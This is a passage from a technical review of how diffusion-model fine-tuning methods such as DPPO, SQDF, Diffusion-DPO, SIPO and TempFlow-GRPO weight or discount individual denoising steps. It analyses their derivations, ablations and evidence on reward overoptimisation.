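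Two other settings affect the balance between steps. One is a floor of 0.1 on the noise level in the probability formula. The original schedule lets the noise fall to about 0.0001 at the last step, which would give that step a native weight of about 900. With the floor, the native weights of the last ten steps in a 20-step schedule of this type all lie between 0.6 and 1.2, ignoring any clipping of the actions. In most tasks the same floor applies to the noise added during sampling, so the sampler also explores at late steps. The other setting is a clipping range that varies by step. Ren and colleagues write that they widen it for earlier steps, but their formula makes it ten times narrower at the noisiest step than at the last. If the formula is right, clipping restrains early steps much more than a γ of 0.99 does.

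Li and Garcke (2026), in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, reuse the discount for a robot moving through a crowd. They reason that earlier steps work on noisier actions and so deserve less credit. They set γ to 0.99 over ten steps and try no other value. Their robot reached its goal in 84.7% of test episodes, against 73.7% for a version that plans one action at a time. Both versions use the same discount, so this comparison doesn't show the discount's effect.

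### Shrinking the reward but not the KL penalty

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies a much stronger late-favouring discount to images. Its method, SQDF, needs a differentiable reward model. SQDF denoises a stored noisy image by one step to get $x'$, then estimates the finished image directly from $x'$ as $f(x')$. The reward model scores this estimate, and the gradient of the score flows back through $f$ and $x'$ into the network. SQDF uses this score in place of the soft Q-function, which is the value of moving to $x'$ after future KL penalties are subtracted.

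With $\text{KL}_k$ for the divergence from the pretrained model at the step with $k$ steps remaining, and $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty, the loss for one step is

$$-\gamma^k\,r\big(f(x')\big)+\alpha\,\text{KL}_k.$$

The discount shrinks the reward at noisy steps but leaves the penalty whole. The loss approximates an objective for the full path of $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\gamma^{T-1}r(x_0)-\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{T-1-k}\,\text{KL}_k\Big].$$

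Here the final reward is multiplied by the same factor at every step, as in the exact gradient above. Dividing by this factor, $\gamma^{T-1}$, leaves the undiscounted reward and a penalty of $\alpha\gamma^{-k}$ on each step. SQDF's discount is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty that grows towards the noisy end of the path. With 50 steps and a γ of 0.9, the penalty on the first step is 175 times the penalty on the last.

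For Gaussian steps and a small change, the best shift of the mean follows directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the estimated reward with respect to $x'$ and $\sigma$ the noise of the step. Setting the derivative of $\gamma^k g\cdot d-\alpha\|d\|^2/2\sigma^2$ to zero gives

$$d=\frac{\gamma^k\sigma^2}{\alpha}\,g.$$

So γ changes the ideal model itself, which it does not do in the derivation by Yang, Chen and Zhou.

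SQDF differentiates through the sampled image, $x'=\mu_\theta+\sigma\epsilon$, instead of the step's log-probability, so its reward gradient isn't divided by the noise and doesn't explode at late steps. Its KL penalty does contain the square of the native weight, so it constrains the network's noise predictions most strongly at late steps.

### Two reasons for the discount

Kang, Lee and colleagues argue that denoising is random, so later steps wash out the effect of an early decision. They cite the original diffusion papers for this claim but do not measure it.

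The earlier example with layout and texture allows a rough check. SQDF uses the original diffusion sampler, whose noise corresponds to $a=\sqrt2$ in Flow-GRPO's formula, well above the usual 0.7. In the limit of very short steps, this noise reduces the influence of the step at $t=0.9$ from 3.0 to 1.8 for layout, and from 0.37 to 0.03 for texture. The early step then has almost no effect on texture, but it still affects layout more than the last step does, which has an influence of 1 on both.

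The other reason is that the value estimate is poor at high noise. The simplest one-step prediction of the finished image is a blurred average of the possible outcomes, which reward models are not trained to score. SQDF reduces this error by using a consistency model, a network trained to produce a finished image from any noise level in one step.

The discount limits how much a bad guess can change the network, but it does not make the guess more accurate. Kang, Lee and colleagues also derive upper and lower bounds on the discounted soft Q-function, and observe that both become $\gamma^k r(f(x'))$ if one replaces the random finished image with its estimated mean. This agreement is little evidence of accuracy, since the replacement is the main source of error.

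### SQDF's ablations and overoptimisation

The ablation trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an aesthetic score with 50 denoising steps. Without a discount (γ = 1), the score rose more slowly at first but ended higher, while prompt alignment and diversity dropped markedly. Among γ values of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95, larger values led to faster learning and higher scores, again with less alignment and diversity. The slow start at γ = 1 breaks the pattern of faster learning at larger γ, which fits the idea that bad guesses at noisy steps mislead training.

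A smaller γ may improve gold scores simply because it strengthens the effective KL penalty, which keeps any model closer to its original quality and variety. To separate this effect from the discount's other effects, one could set γ = 1 and raise $\alpha$ until the proxy scores match. Kang, Lee and colleagues vary $\alpha$ when they compare SQDF with other methods, but not at γ = 1.

They tested the value estimate separately by replacing the consistency model with the simple one-step guess, which lowered the aesthetic score from 7.87 to 7.10 and slightly raised diversity. If the discount helps mainly by suppressing bad guesses, it should help less when the guesses are good. They did not test this by trying different discounts with the simple guess.

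A further experiment used γ to choose which stored images to train on. Images were drawn in proportion to $\gamma^t r$, which favours nearly clean images from high-reward paths. The aesthetic score rose faster than with uniform draws, but above a score of about 7, alignment and diversity were worse. Favouring late steps or favouring high rewards could be responsible, but training more on late steps is evidently not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

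SQDF as a whole resists overoptimisation well. Kang, Lee and colleagues compare methods at equal proxy scores, which the experiments on the early-favouring discount did not do. When they trained on HPSv2, SQDF had the highest alignment and diversity at each reward level. When they trained on the aesthetic score, alignment and diversity fell sharply for DRaFT and ReFL, two methods that use the reward gradient without a KL penalty. They also added KL penalties of varying strength to DRaFT and to the method of Black and colleagues, but SQDF still had the better trade-off on most measures.

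The gap was widest when the methods could query the true aesthetic score only 15,360 times and had to train on a learned substitute. SQDF and SEIKO, a rival method with its own KL penalty, reached similar aesthetic scores of 7.87 and 7.80, but SQDF's images scored 1.14 on ImageReward while SEIKO's scored −1.69. On the larger SDXL model, SQDF raised the aesthetic score from 5.45 to 7.86 and ImageReward from 0.88 to 1.21, but reduced a measure of diversity from 0.72 to 0.57. These comparisons test the discount together with the consistency model, the stored images and the KL penalty, so they don't isolate the discount's effect.

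They also seem to conflict with *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, which likewise uses reward gradients but found more reward hacking when training concentrated on late steps. SQDF's KL penalty, which is strictest on late noise predictions, may let it emphasise late steps without this problem.

### Learning the credit of each step

*DIA* criticises DPPO's discount for depending only on a step's position, not on what the step did. It instead learns the value of partly denoised actions. One network estimates the return of a finished action chunk, and another learns to predict that estimate from partly denoised versions of the chunk. A step that turns $x$ into $x'$ is then credited with the difference $V(s,x')-V(s,x)$, smoothed over the steps that follow.

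DIA adds this step advantage to the shared one:

$$\hat A=\hat A_{\text{shared}}+0.5\,c\,\hat A_{\text{step}},$$

where $c$ gives the two the same standard deviation. The listed training settings still include a denoising discount of 0.9 to 0.99, so DIA supplements the fixed schedule and doesn't replace it. No experiment removes the discount.

The two advantages have the same expected gradient when the value estimates are exact and there is no discount, so the benefit should come from less noise in the training signal. A control experiment supports this: on Transport, a task for two robot arms, replacing the value differences with random numbers of the same size gave a training reward of 299, compared with 318 for DPPO and 375 for DIA.

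| Task | DPPO: return (success) | DIA: return (success) |
|---|---|---|
| Can | 210 (100%) | 221 (98%) |
| Square | 287 (98%) | 302 (98%) |
| Transport | 356 (90%) | 439 (91%) |
| Table leg assembly | 203 (79%) | 227 (82%) |
| Lamp assembly | 447 (35%) | 538 (47%) |

On the first three tasks, DIA mostly improved on DPPO by finishing sooner, not by succeeding more often. Its median completion time on Transport was 21% shorter. The largest difference was on a kitchen task with four subtasks, where no demonstration contained all four. DIA completed all four in 69% of episodes and DPPO in none. DIA's training iterations took 2–5% longer than DPPO's.

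In Avoid, *DIA* studied a policy that was switching from passing an obstacle on the right to passing it on the left. It fixed the robot's position and the partly denoised action at the start of the ten trained steps, sampled 400 continuations, and grouped them by side. The learned values of the two groups were equal at first, then differed by 0.32 after two steps, 0.56 after four and 0.99 after ten, so about a third of the gap appeared in the first two steps. This result comes from one position in one training run and relies on a learned estimate of value, but it does not support a schedule that gives those steps the least credit.

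### Why opposite discounts can both help

The arguments for favouring early steps and for favouring late steps conflict less than they seem to. The table compares the early-favouring loss with SQDF, which has the most explicit argument for favouring late steps.

| Premise about | Yang, Chen and Zhou | SQDF |
|---|---|---|
| What early steps decide | The outline, which viewers judge first | Little, because later randomness washes it out |
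| The signal at early steps | A label on the finished image | A score for a poor guess at the finished image |
| The pull towards the pretrained model | Weakens at late steps along with the preference | Stays at full strength at early steps while the reward shrinks |

Both views on the first premise could be partly right, since early steps can fix the layout while later noise overwrites their effect on detail. The single-step noise experiment favours early steps, but it can't test whether later noise overwrites their effect because it finishes each image deterministically. The other two premises describe the training methods, and each can hold for its own method.

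The randomness of later steps could explain a general preference for late steps, but it does not distinguish these two methods, because both train on random paths. Ren and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared noise at every denoising step with noise added only to the final action. Noise at every step led to faster learning on the Can and Square tasks, so the earlier noise was useful, but they did not also vary the discount.

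The difference between images and short action vectors can't explain the disagreement over images either, because Yang, Chen and Zhou trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps and HPSv2 as the reward, as did Kang, Lee and colleagues, yet they discounted in opposite directions, with γ values of 0.9 and 0.93. The difference may matter for robots, where an action chunk for the Can task has only 28 numbers and success can depend on fine precision. But the Avoid task also uses short action vectors and needed its early steps, which suggests that the important factor is whether the reward depends on a coarse choice.

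The two image methods do differ in their exposure to errors in the value estimate. SQDF relies on a guess at the finished image from every noise level, which the preference loss doesn't use. The ablations of γ and of the consistency model are both relevant to this explanation, but the experiment combining them, which would settle the question, is missing. The explanation can't apply to DPPO, which never estimates the value of a noisy action.

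Native weights could explain all three cases. In the preference loss, a discount on late steps suppresses a few very large gradients. DPPO and SQDF don't have the same reason to suppress late steps, because DPPO's noise floor keeps the late weights moderate and SQDF's reward gradient has no native weight. None of the four papers in this section tests this explanation. One test would be to repeat DPPO's comparison of γ values without the floor on the probability formula. If native weights are the cause, the best γ should move towards favouring early steps.

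## Weights across noise levels when preference training uses re-noised images

The native weight also appears in the derivation of Diffusion-DPO, which trains on finished images with fresh noise added and needs no stored generation paths. The practical loss drops this weight, and several later methods use a different one instead.

### From a generation path to one noise level

Take a finished image $x_0$ and add noise $\epsilon$ to get a noisy image $x_t$. Given both images, Bayes' rule yields the distribution of the slightly cleaner image between them, $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)$. This is a Gaussian with the same mean formula as the model's own denoising step, except that the true noise takes the place of the predicted noise. In units of the step's noise, the model's mean is therefore off by $w(t)(\epsilon_\theta-\epsilon)$, where $w(t)$ is the native weight. Write $\ell_t$ for the step's log-ratio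 against the reference model. Its average over this Gaussian is

$$\mathbb E_q[\ell_t]=\frac{w(t)^2}{2}\Big(\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2\Big)=\frac{w(t)^2}{2}\,r_t(x_0).$$

The bracket is the familiar implicit reward $r_t$, so a comparison of paths has become a comparison of denoising errors at one noise level. Diffusion-DPO draws one of $T$ levels at random for each pair of images and minimises

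$$-\mathbb E_t\,\log\,\text{sigmoid}\Big(\beta T\,\omega(t)\big[r_t(x_0^w)-r_t(x_0^l)\big]\Big).$$

In the exact derivation, the weight $\omega(t)$ is $w(t)^2/2$. For the original diffusion sampler, $w(t)^2$ is $\text{SNR}_{t-1}/\text{SNR}_t-1$, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. *Linear-DPO* (2026) accordingly writes the weight as a function of SNR. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that Diffusion-DPO uses a constant weight in practice.

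Replacing the exact $w(t)^2$ with a constant makes the most difference for nearly clean images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 1,000 noise levels, numbered from nearly clean to nearly pure noise. The exact $w(t)^2$ is 0.012 at level 1,000, 0.0065 near level 400, 0.013 at level 100, 0.11 at level 10 and 1.0 at level 2. It is infinite at level 1, but if that level is left out, levels 2 to 10 would hold about 22% of the total weight. A constant removes this peak, so Diffusion-DPO already gives late steps less weight than its derivation does. With a constant, the terms also no longer add up to the log-ratio of a whole path.

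### The weight as a regularisation strength

The weight multiplies $\beta$, the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Lee, Li and colleagues therefore describe a weight as a separate $\beta_t=\beta\,\omega(t)$ for each noise level, in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025). Suppose that people prefer the first image of a pair with log-odds $\Delta$. The loss at level $t$ is then lowest when

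$$r_t(x_0^w)-r_t(x_0^l)=\frac{\Delta}{\beta T\,\omega(t)}.$$

Halving the weight doubles the gap the model has to open between the two images, so it has to move further from the reference. A large weight speeds up learning at first, because the initial gradient is proportional to the weight, but keeps the model closer to the reference in the end. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), if $\beta$ is too small, the model drifts from the reference, loses diversity and becomes prone to reward hacking.

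*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports this problem in a flow model. An error in the predicted noise is $1-t$ times the error in the predicted velocity. A constant weight on squared noise errors therefore becomes

$$\beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2$$

on squared velocity errors, which vanishes at pure noise. This schedule led to reward hacking and visual artefacts, so the method, Flow-DPO, uses a constant $\beta$ on velocity errors instead. One network serves all noise levels, so changes learned at other levels may have carried over to the noisy ones, where almost nothing held them back. *ColorFLUX* (2026), on colouring old photographs, nevertheless writes its loss with the factor $(1-t)^2$.

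A constant weight on noise errors is therefore not constant when expressed as a weight on velocity errors. The table expresses three choices as weights on squared velocity errors, each scaled to equal 1 at $t=0.5$. The exact weight approaches $(1-t)/t$ as the steps get shorter.

| Flow time $t$ | Exact weight | Constant on noise errors | Constant on velocity errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1 |
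| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3.2 | 1 |

### Sampling a level more often or weighting it more

Another way to emphasise a noise level is to draw it more often. *Timestep Weighting* (2026), which studies reward-based training with a similar denoising loss, gives the relation between the two. If levels come from a distribution $p$ and $f(t)$ is the loss at level $t$, then

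$$\mathbb E_{t\sim p}\big[\omega(t)f(t)\big]=Z\,\mathbb E_{t\sim p_\omega}\big[f(t)\big],\qquad p_\omega(t)=\frac{p(t)\,\omega(t)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average weight. Doubling a level's loss therefore has the same average effect as drawing that level twice as often, apart from the overall scale.

But Diffusion-DPO puts the weight inside the sigmoid, where this identity doesn't apply. Let $m$ be the number inside the sigmoid when the weight is 1. With weight $\omega$, the gradient is proportional to $\omega\,\text{sigmoid}(-\omega m)$.

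| $m$ | Unchanged | Level drawn twice as often | Weight doubled inside the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

At the start of training, doubling a noise level's weight inside the sigmoid has the same effect as drawing that level twice as often. Once the model gives the preferred image a probability of 71% ($m=0.88$), doubling the weight no longer increases the gradient, and beyond that point it reduces it. Changing the weight also moves the minimum of that level's loss, which drawing the level more often does not do.

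The difference matters only if training moves $m$ far enough from 0. When Kang and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000, equivalent to dividing every weight by five, their average win rate rose only from 69.4% to 69.5%. This suggests that, as with the discounted loss, the sigmoid stayed nearly linear and AdamW cancelled the rescaling. Weights that differ between noise levels would still change how much each level contributes to training relative to the others.

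### Raising the weight of noisy levels

Kang and colleagues wanted to correct an imbalance in the implicit reward, $r_t$. They divided the noise levels into ten intervals, drew 500 pairs from the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set for each, and averaged the size of the reward. It was smallest at what they call earlier timesteps. They mean the noisy steps at the start of generation, since they say these steps form an image's semantic structure. The numbering in their formulas is less clear, because $t$ increases towards pure noise in their diffusion equations but away from it in the sampling rule $\gamma^t$, which they take from Yang, Chen and Zhou.

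Much of the imbalance comes from measuring error in the predicted noise rather than in the predicted clean image. The squared error in the predicted noise equals the signal-to-noise ratio times the squared error in the predicted clean image. At a ratio of 0.01, a given squared error in the predicted image therefore counts a hundredth as much as it does at a ratio of 1. So a small implicit reward at high noise levels doesn't show that the model has learned little there.

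Kang and colleagues first sampled early steps more often, with a discount of γ = 0.9, and then added a weight inside the sigmoid:

$$\omega(t)=1+\alpha\,\text{norm}\big(1/\sqrt{\text{SNR}_t}\big),$$

with $\alpha$ set to 1 or 2. If the normalisation maps its argument onto the range from 0 to 1, then for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and $\alpha=1$ the weight is 1.1 at level 500, 1.6 at level 900 and 2 at level 1,000. It mainly affects the noisiest levels, and it is far too mild to even out the rewards.

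The table gives win rates against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over five scoring models.

| Reference model | Sampling | Weight $\omega(t)$ | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Uniform | Constant | 69.4% |
| Fixed | More early steps | Constant | 67.8% |
| Updated | Uniform | Constant | 76.8% |
| Updated | More early steps | Constant | 77.0% |
| Updated | More early steps | Higher at early steps | 78.8% |

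Most of the gain comes from updating the reference model during training. The weight adds 1.9 points and improves all five scores, with the largest gains on HPSv2 (from 80.8% to 83.8%) and CLIP (from 61.6% to 64.6%). Each win rate is calculated from 2,500 images, so its sampling error is nearly a point. Kang and colleagues did not try the weight with uniform sampling or a fixed reference, so it may work only in this combination.

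They also estimated how far the updated reference model had moved from the original at each noise level. Oversampling made it diverge sharply at early steps. Adding the weight reduced this divergence, even though the scores rose. This fits how the two techniques differ. Sampling a noise level more often only speeds up learning at that level, while a weight inside the sigmoid also strengthens the pull towards the reference. Kang and colleagues offer the same interpretation.

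### Sigmoid weighting

Lee and colleagues train without human labels. For each prompt, the model makes 16 images, and reward models estimate how often each image would beat the others. The loss is the squared difference between the gap in these win rates and $\beta$ times the gap in implicit rewards. The method multiplies the implicit reward by

$$\omega(t)=\text{sigmoid}\big(b-\log\text{SNR}_t\big).$$

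This weight is close to 1 at noisy levels and falls towards 0 as the image becomes clean. (A formula in the appendix has the opposite sign, but the accompanying text and the conversion to flow models both support this version.)

On SDXL, the best bias $b$ was 1.5. With SDXL's usual noise schedule, this keeps the weight above one half from about level 160 to level 1,000, but the weight is only 0.04 at level 10. It therefore mostly reduces the influence of the cleanest sixth of the levels and weights the others fairly evenly. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a flow model, the best bias was −1. As a factor on squared velocity errors, the weight then peaks at $t=0.62$ and falls to about a third of its peak at $t=0.9$ and a seventh at $t=0.1$. Lee and colleagues report similar performance from sampling noise levels from a log-normal distribution, a common way to concentrate training on the middle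 levels.

The table shows win rates against the original models. MPS scores general preference, VQAscore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and VILA rates aesthetics.

| Model and weight | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, constant | 56.5% | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| SDXL, $b=1$ | 59.1% | 54.5% | 73.3% |
| SDXL, $b=1.5$ | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| SDXL, $b=2$ | 58.6% | 52.6% | 75.2% |
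| SD3 Medium, constant | 54.9% | 53.6% | 55.7% |
| SD3 Medium, $b=0$ | 57.0% | 53.9% | 66.9% |
| SD3 Medium, $b=-1$ | 59.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% |

Every sigmoid weight did better than the constant on all three scores. All three were also training rewards, so the ablation shows that the weight improves proxy scores but doesn't test it on a gold score. Another run by Lee and colleagues shows that the weight doesn't prevent overoptimisation. When they trained SDXL with sigmoid-weighted DPO on VILA alone, its images won 81.8% of comparisons with the original model's on VILA but only 46.4% on VQAscore, so they matched their prompts less well than the original model's did.

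### Masking nearly clean images

*SIPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the noise levels that make Diffusion-DPO unstable. It computes the ratio of a denoising step's probability under the model to its probability under the forward distribution $q$. The average logarithm of this ratio is $-\tfrac12w(t)^2\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2$, by the formula for Gaussian log-ratios. Both factors are large for nearly clean images, where the native weight peaks and the faint noise is hard to predict.

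The measurements agree. The ratio was below 0.9 only at levels 0 to 63 of 1,000, where at least 94% of the variance comes from the image. SIPO calls these levels early timesteps, but they occur late in generation. Its advice to avoid them is therefore consistent with the advice of Kang and colleagues to favour earlier steps of generation.

Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic in three ways. When they trained on all noise levels, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected images both fell, and the gap between them stayed small and unsteady. Training only on levels 60 to 1,000 made the gap wider and steadier, though both rewards still fell. When they also used the importance ratio and dropped any level where it was below 0.9, the rewards of preferred images rose and those of rejected images fell.

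The first method, DPO-C&M, masks the unreliable levels and multiplies the loss by the ratio, clipped to within $\varepsilon$ of 1. The second, SIPO, puts the clipped inverse ratio inside the sigmoid. At the best setting, $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor can only vary between 0.9 and 1.1. The main text multiplies by it and the appendix divides by it, but the difference can hardly matter over so narrow a range, and most of the effect probably comes from the mask.

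The results fit this reading. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore was 20.97 with Diffusion-DPO, 21.57 with DPO-C&M and 21.68 with SIPO. The methods differed more on the video model CogVideoX-2B, which scored 80.91 on the VBench benchmark before training. After 1,000 updates, it scored 67.28 with Diffusion-DPO, 81.46 with DPO-C&M and 81.68 with SIPO. In the video experiments, Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.02 for the other two because the methods did best at different values. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

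Training on levels 60 to 1,000 resembles the control suggested earlier for the discounted preference loss, which was to leave out only the last few steps. It drops only 6% of the levels and hardly raises the share of noisy ones, yet it made training steadier. Some of the benefit attributed to emphasising early steps in other methods may therefore come from removing a few disruptive late ones. However, the evidence from this run covers only implicit rewards, not image quality.

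Masking and importance ratios did not make poorly matched data useful. Yang and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on images from much stronger generators, such as FLUX and DALL·E 3. Plain Diffusion-DPO lowered the model's HPSv2 score, and adding importance ratios only kept the score at its original level.

### A separate weight for each pair

All of these weights except SIPO's ratio depend only on the noise level. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the pair of images to compute the weights, on the grounds that differences in layout show up at other noise levels than differences in fine detail. It adds the same noise to both images, compares the frozen reference model's errors at four noise levels, and gives the largest weights to the levels where the errors differ most. It then mixes these weights equally with a fixed prior, interpolates to the remaining levels and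 puts the result inside the sigmoid. ToPO also weights regions of the image, partly according to the words of the prompt.

When Xu and colleagues set the noise-level weight to 1 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore fell from 21.54 to 21.24 and HPSv2 from 0.290 to 0.288, while the aesthetic score did not change. Removing all the weights at once also gave a PickScore of 21.24, so the effects of the individual weights do not sum to their combined effect. Shuffling the weights at random gave 21.38, preserving nearly half of the 0.30-point gain from the full weighting. Each configuration was run only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

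The noise level that gets the most weight varies from pair to pair. Errors in predicted noise are larger for nearly clean images, so the differences between these errors are probably larger too. The part of the weight that comes from the images may therefore be larger at late denoising steps, though the prior may offset this.

### The direction of the weights and overoptimisation

| Method | Change to the loss | Effect on the emphasis |
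|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Replaces the exact weight with a constant | Removes the peak at nearly clean levels |
| Flow-DPO | Moves the constant from noise errors to velocity errors | Raises noisy levels |
| Kang and colleagues | Skewed sampling and a weight inside the sigmoid | Raises noisy levels |
| Lee and colleagues | Sigmoid weight on the implicit reward | Lowers clean levels; peaks near the middle in flow models |
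| SIPO | Masks levels with a low importance ratio | Removes the cleanest 6% |
| ToPO | Weight from the reference model's errors | Varies by pair |

All the methods except ToPO give less weight to nearly clean images. They disagree about the noisiest levels. Kang and colleagues give these the most weight, while Lee and colleagues reduce their weight in flow models. The case for reducing the weight of the last denoising steps is therefore stronger than the case for concentrating weight on the first ones.

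None of the papers on these methods plots proxy and gold scores under different weights, which would show whether a weight delays overoptimisation. Flow-DPO's switch to a constant weight is the most direct evidence linking a weight to reward hacking, but that evidence is a description of failed runs. Kang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues train on human choices and report scores from separate models. PickScore is not a fully independent check on their results, because its developers also trained it on Pick-a-Pic.

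SIPO's experiments come closest because they track quality over long training runs. Diffusion-DPO's HPSv2 and PickScore results dropped noticeably after 4,000 updates, and its images developed halos, while SIPO's scores held up. Yang and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting and reward hacking, but in their plot, Diffusion-DPO's loss also rises late in training. If the training objective and the evaluation scores worsen together, instability is a more likely cause than overoptimisation.

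In another experiment, they repeatedly generated videos, ranked them with a fixed reward model and trained on the rankings. Over ten rounds, Diffusion-DPO's VBench score fell, while SIPO's stayed stable or rose slightly. The video model could have learned to exploit the reward model here, but the comparison tracks only VBench, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's scores kept rising as quality fell.

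## Weighting the policy-gradient loss by noise level or step length

Diffusion-DPO drops the native weight from its practical loss, but policy-gradient training keeps it because the weight is part of the gradient of each step's log-probability. Two methods from 2025 counteract this weight. TempFlow-GRPO, by He and colleagues, multiplies each step's loss by the amount of noise the sampler injects at that step. Proportionate Credit Policy Optimization (PCPO), by Lee and Ye, makes each step's weight proportional to the step's length. The two rules have different justifications, but they give the same relative weights under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule.

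### Multiplying each step's loss by its noise

The noise injected at a step has standard deviation $s=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$. He and colleagues divide these values by their mean $\bar s$ over all steps, so that the weights average 1, and multiply each step's clipped term by the result:

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\frac{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\bar s}\,\min\big(\rho_t^iA_t^i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_t^i\big).$$

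For ten equal steps and a noise strength of $a=0.7$, the weight is about 2.1 at $t=0.9$, 0.7 at $t=0.5$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$.

He and colleagues describe this as stronger optimisation in the early steps, where exploration has the most effect. The algebra suggests a different description. Multiplying Flow-GRPO's native weight by the injected noise gives

$$\Big(\frac1a+\frac a2\Big)\sqrt{\frac{\Delta t\,(1-t)}{t}}\;\times\;a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}\,\sqrt{\Delta t}=\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\Big)\Delta t.$$

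The factors that depend on the noise level cancel, so the scale term changes from $\sqrt{\Delta t(1-t)/t}$ to $\Delta t$. With equal steps, the term no longer varies ninefold between $t=0.9$ and $t=0.1$. For a single sampled gradient, the weight therefore removes the extra emphasis on late steps without shifting it to early ones.

### The advantage that the derivation assumes

The scale term multiplies $A\epsilon_k$, the advantage times the noise drawn at step $k$. He and colleagues' argument also needs the average of this product to have the same length at every step. Their branching design provides that. As shown earlier, normalising the rewards of images that differ at only one step leaves $\mathbb E[A\epsilon_k]=g_k/\|g_k\|$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to that step's result. With the weight, the expected gradient of the step is

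$$-\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\Big)\frac{\Delta t}{\bar s}\;\frac{g_k}{\|g_k\|}\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta.$$

The true gradient of the expected reward is proportional to $\Delta t\,g_k$. Normalising each branching step separately divides out both the noise $s_k$ and the step influence $\|g_k\|$. In this design, the weight restores the noise factor, which corrects part of the distortion caused by the normalisation.

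Ordinary Flow-GRPO has no such distortion. All steps share one final advantage, whose average product with $\epsilon_k$ is $s_kg_k/S$, with $S$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The same weight then produces

$$-\Big(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\Big)\Delta t\;\frac{s_k}{\bar s}\;\frac{g_k}{S}\cdot\nabla_\theta v_\theta,$$

which counts the noise twice. Of two steps with equal length and influence, the one at $t=0.9$ now has nine times the expected gradient of the one at $t=0.1$. Here the emphasis on early steps is real.

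TempFlow-GRPO can count the noise once or twice, depending on which images it compares. By default it draws four starting noises per prompt and makes six branches from each. With seed grouping, the advantage is computed from only the six branches that share a starting noise, as the derivation requires. If it is computed from all 24 images, the standard deviation also includes the differences between starting noises. Those differences don't depend on the step where the branches split, so when they dominate, the divisor is nearly the same at every step and the noise counts twice.

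### TempFlow-GRPO's results

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, TempFlow-GRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.97 in 3,800 training steps. Flow-GRPO reached 0.88 in the same number of steps. TempFlow-GRPO passed 0.95 after about 2,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed 5,600 to reach that score.

He and colleagues attribute most of this to the weight. They report that at 1,200 steps it raised the GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about 5 points and seed grouping 2. The three gains probably don't share a baseline, because adding them all to 0.82 would give 0.99, which is more than the complete method ever scored. On PickScore, He and colleagues added branching first, then the weight, then seed grouping. If they did the same on GenEval, the model that scored 0.82 already had branching, and the weight's gain, the largest of the three, was measured without seed grouping, a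 case the derivation doesn't cover.

On PickScore, the full method finished about 1.7% above Flow-GRPO and 1.0% above a version of Flow-GRPO with steadier reward normalisation. On FLUX, with the preference model HPSv3 as the reward, it matched Flow-GRPO's 300-step result in 80 steps.

Comparing by training steps makes the full method look more efficient than it is, because branching at every denoising step means finishing many more images. He et al. estimate that, with ten denoising steps, sampling takes about 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO, while the weighting adds none. At high resolution, TempFlow-GRPO still reached Flow-GRPO's final score in a third to a half of the total time.

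Nearly all these scores come from the reward used in training. He and colleagues trained FLUX on HPSv3 and PickScore together and improved both, so neither was an independent gold score in that run. Their best indirect evidence against overoptimisation is that the KL divergence from the original model stayed below Flow-GRPO's throughout training. However, later tests found that noise-aware weighting makes overoptimisation start sooner.

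### Credit proportional to step length

Lee and Ye regard the native weights as a by-product of the sampler's mathematics and want each step's credit to be proportional to its length. Diffusion models have evenly spaced steps, so this gives every step equal weight.

One method gives all steps equal weight by changing the sampler. The original weight $w(t)$ of a DDIM step depends on its noise $\sigma_t$, so the method sets the formula for $w(t)$ equal to a constant $w^*$ and solves for a new $\sigma_t$ at each step. It then rescales the common weight to the mean of the original weights, which keeps the overall size of the updates comparable.

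The equation has no solution if $w^*$ is too small. Setting the derivative of $w(t)$ with respect to $\sigma_t$ to zero shows that each step's weight is smallest at the noise of the original diffusion sampler, so $w^*$ must be at least as large as the largest of these minimum weights. In the 50-step example for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the largest minimum is 3.3, at the 49th step.

Lee and Ye use $w^*=4.5$ before rescaling and describe the new noise levels as close to the original ones. This doesn't seem to match the equation, which would cut the noise of a middle step from about 0.30 to 0.013 at that value. Either the published constant is on another scale, or the sampler explores far less than their description implies.

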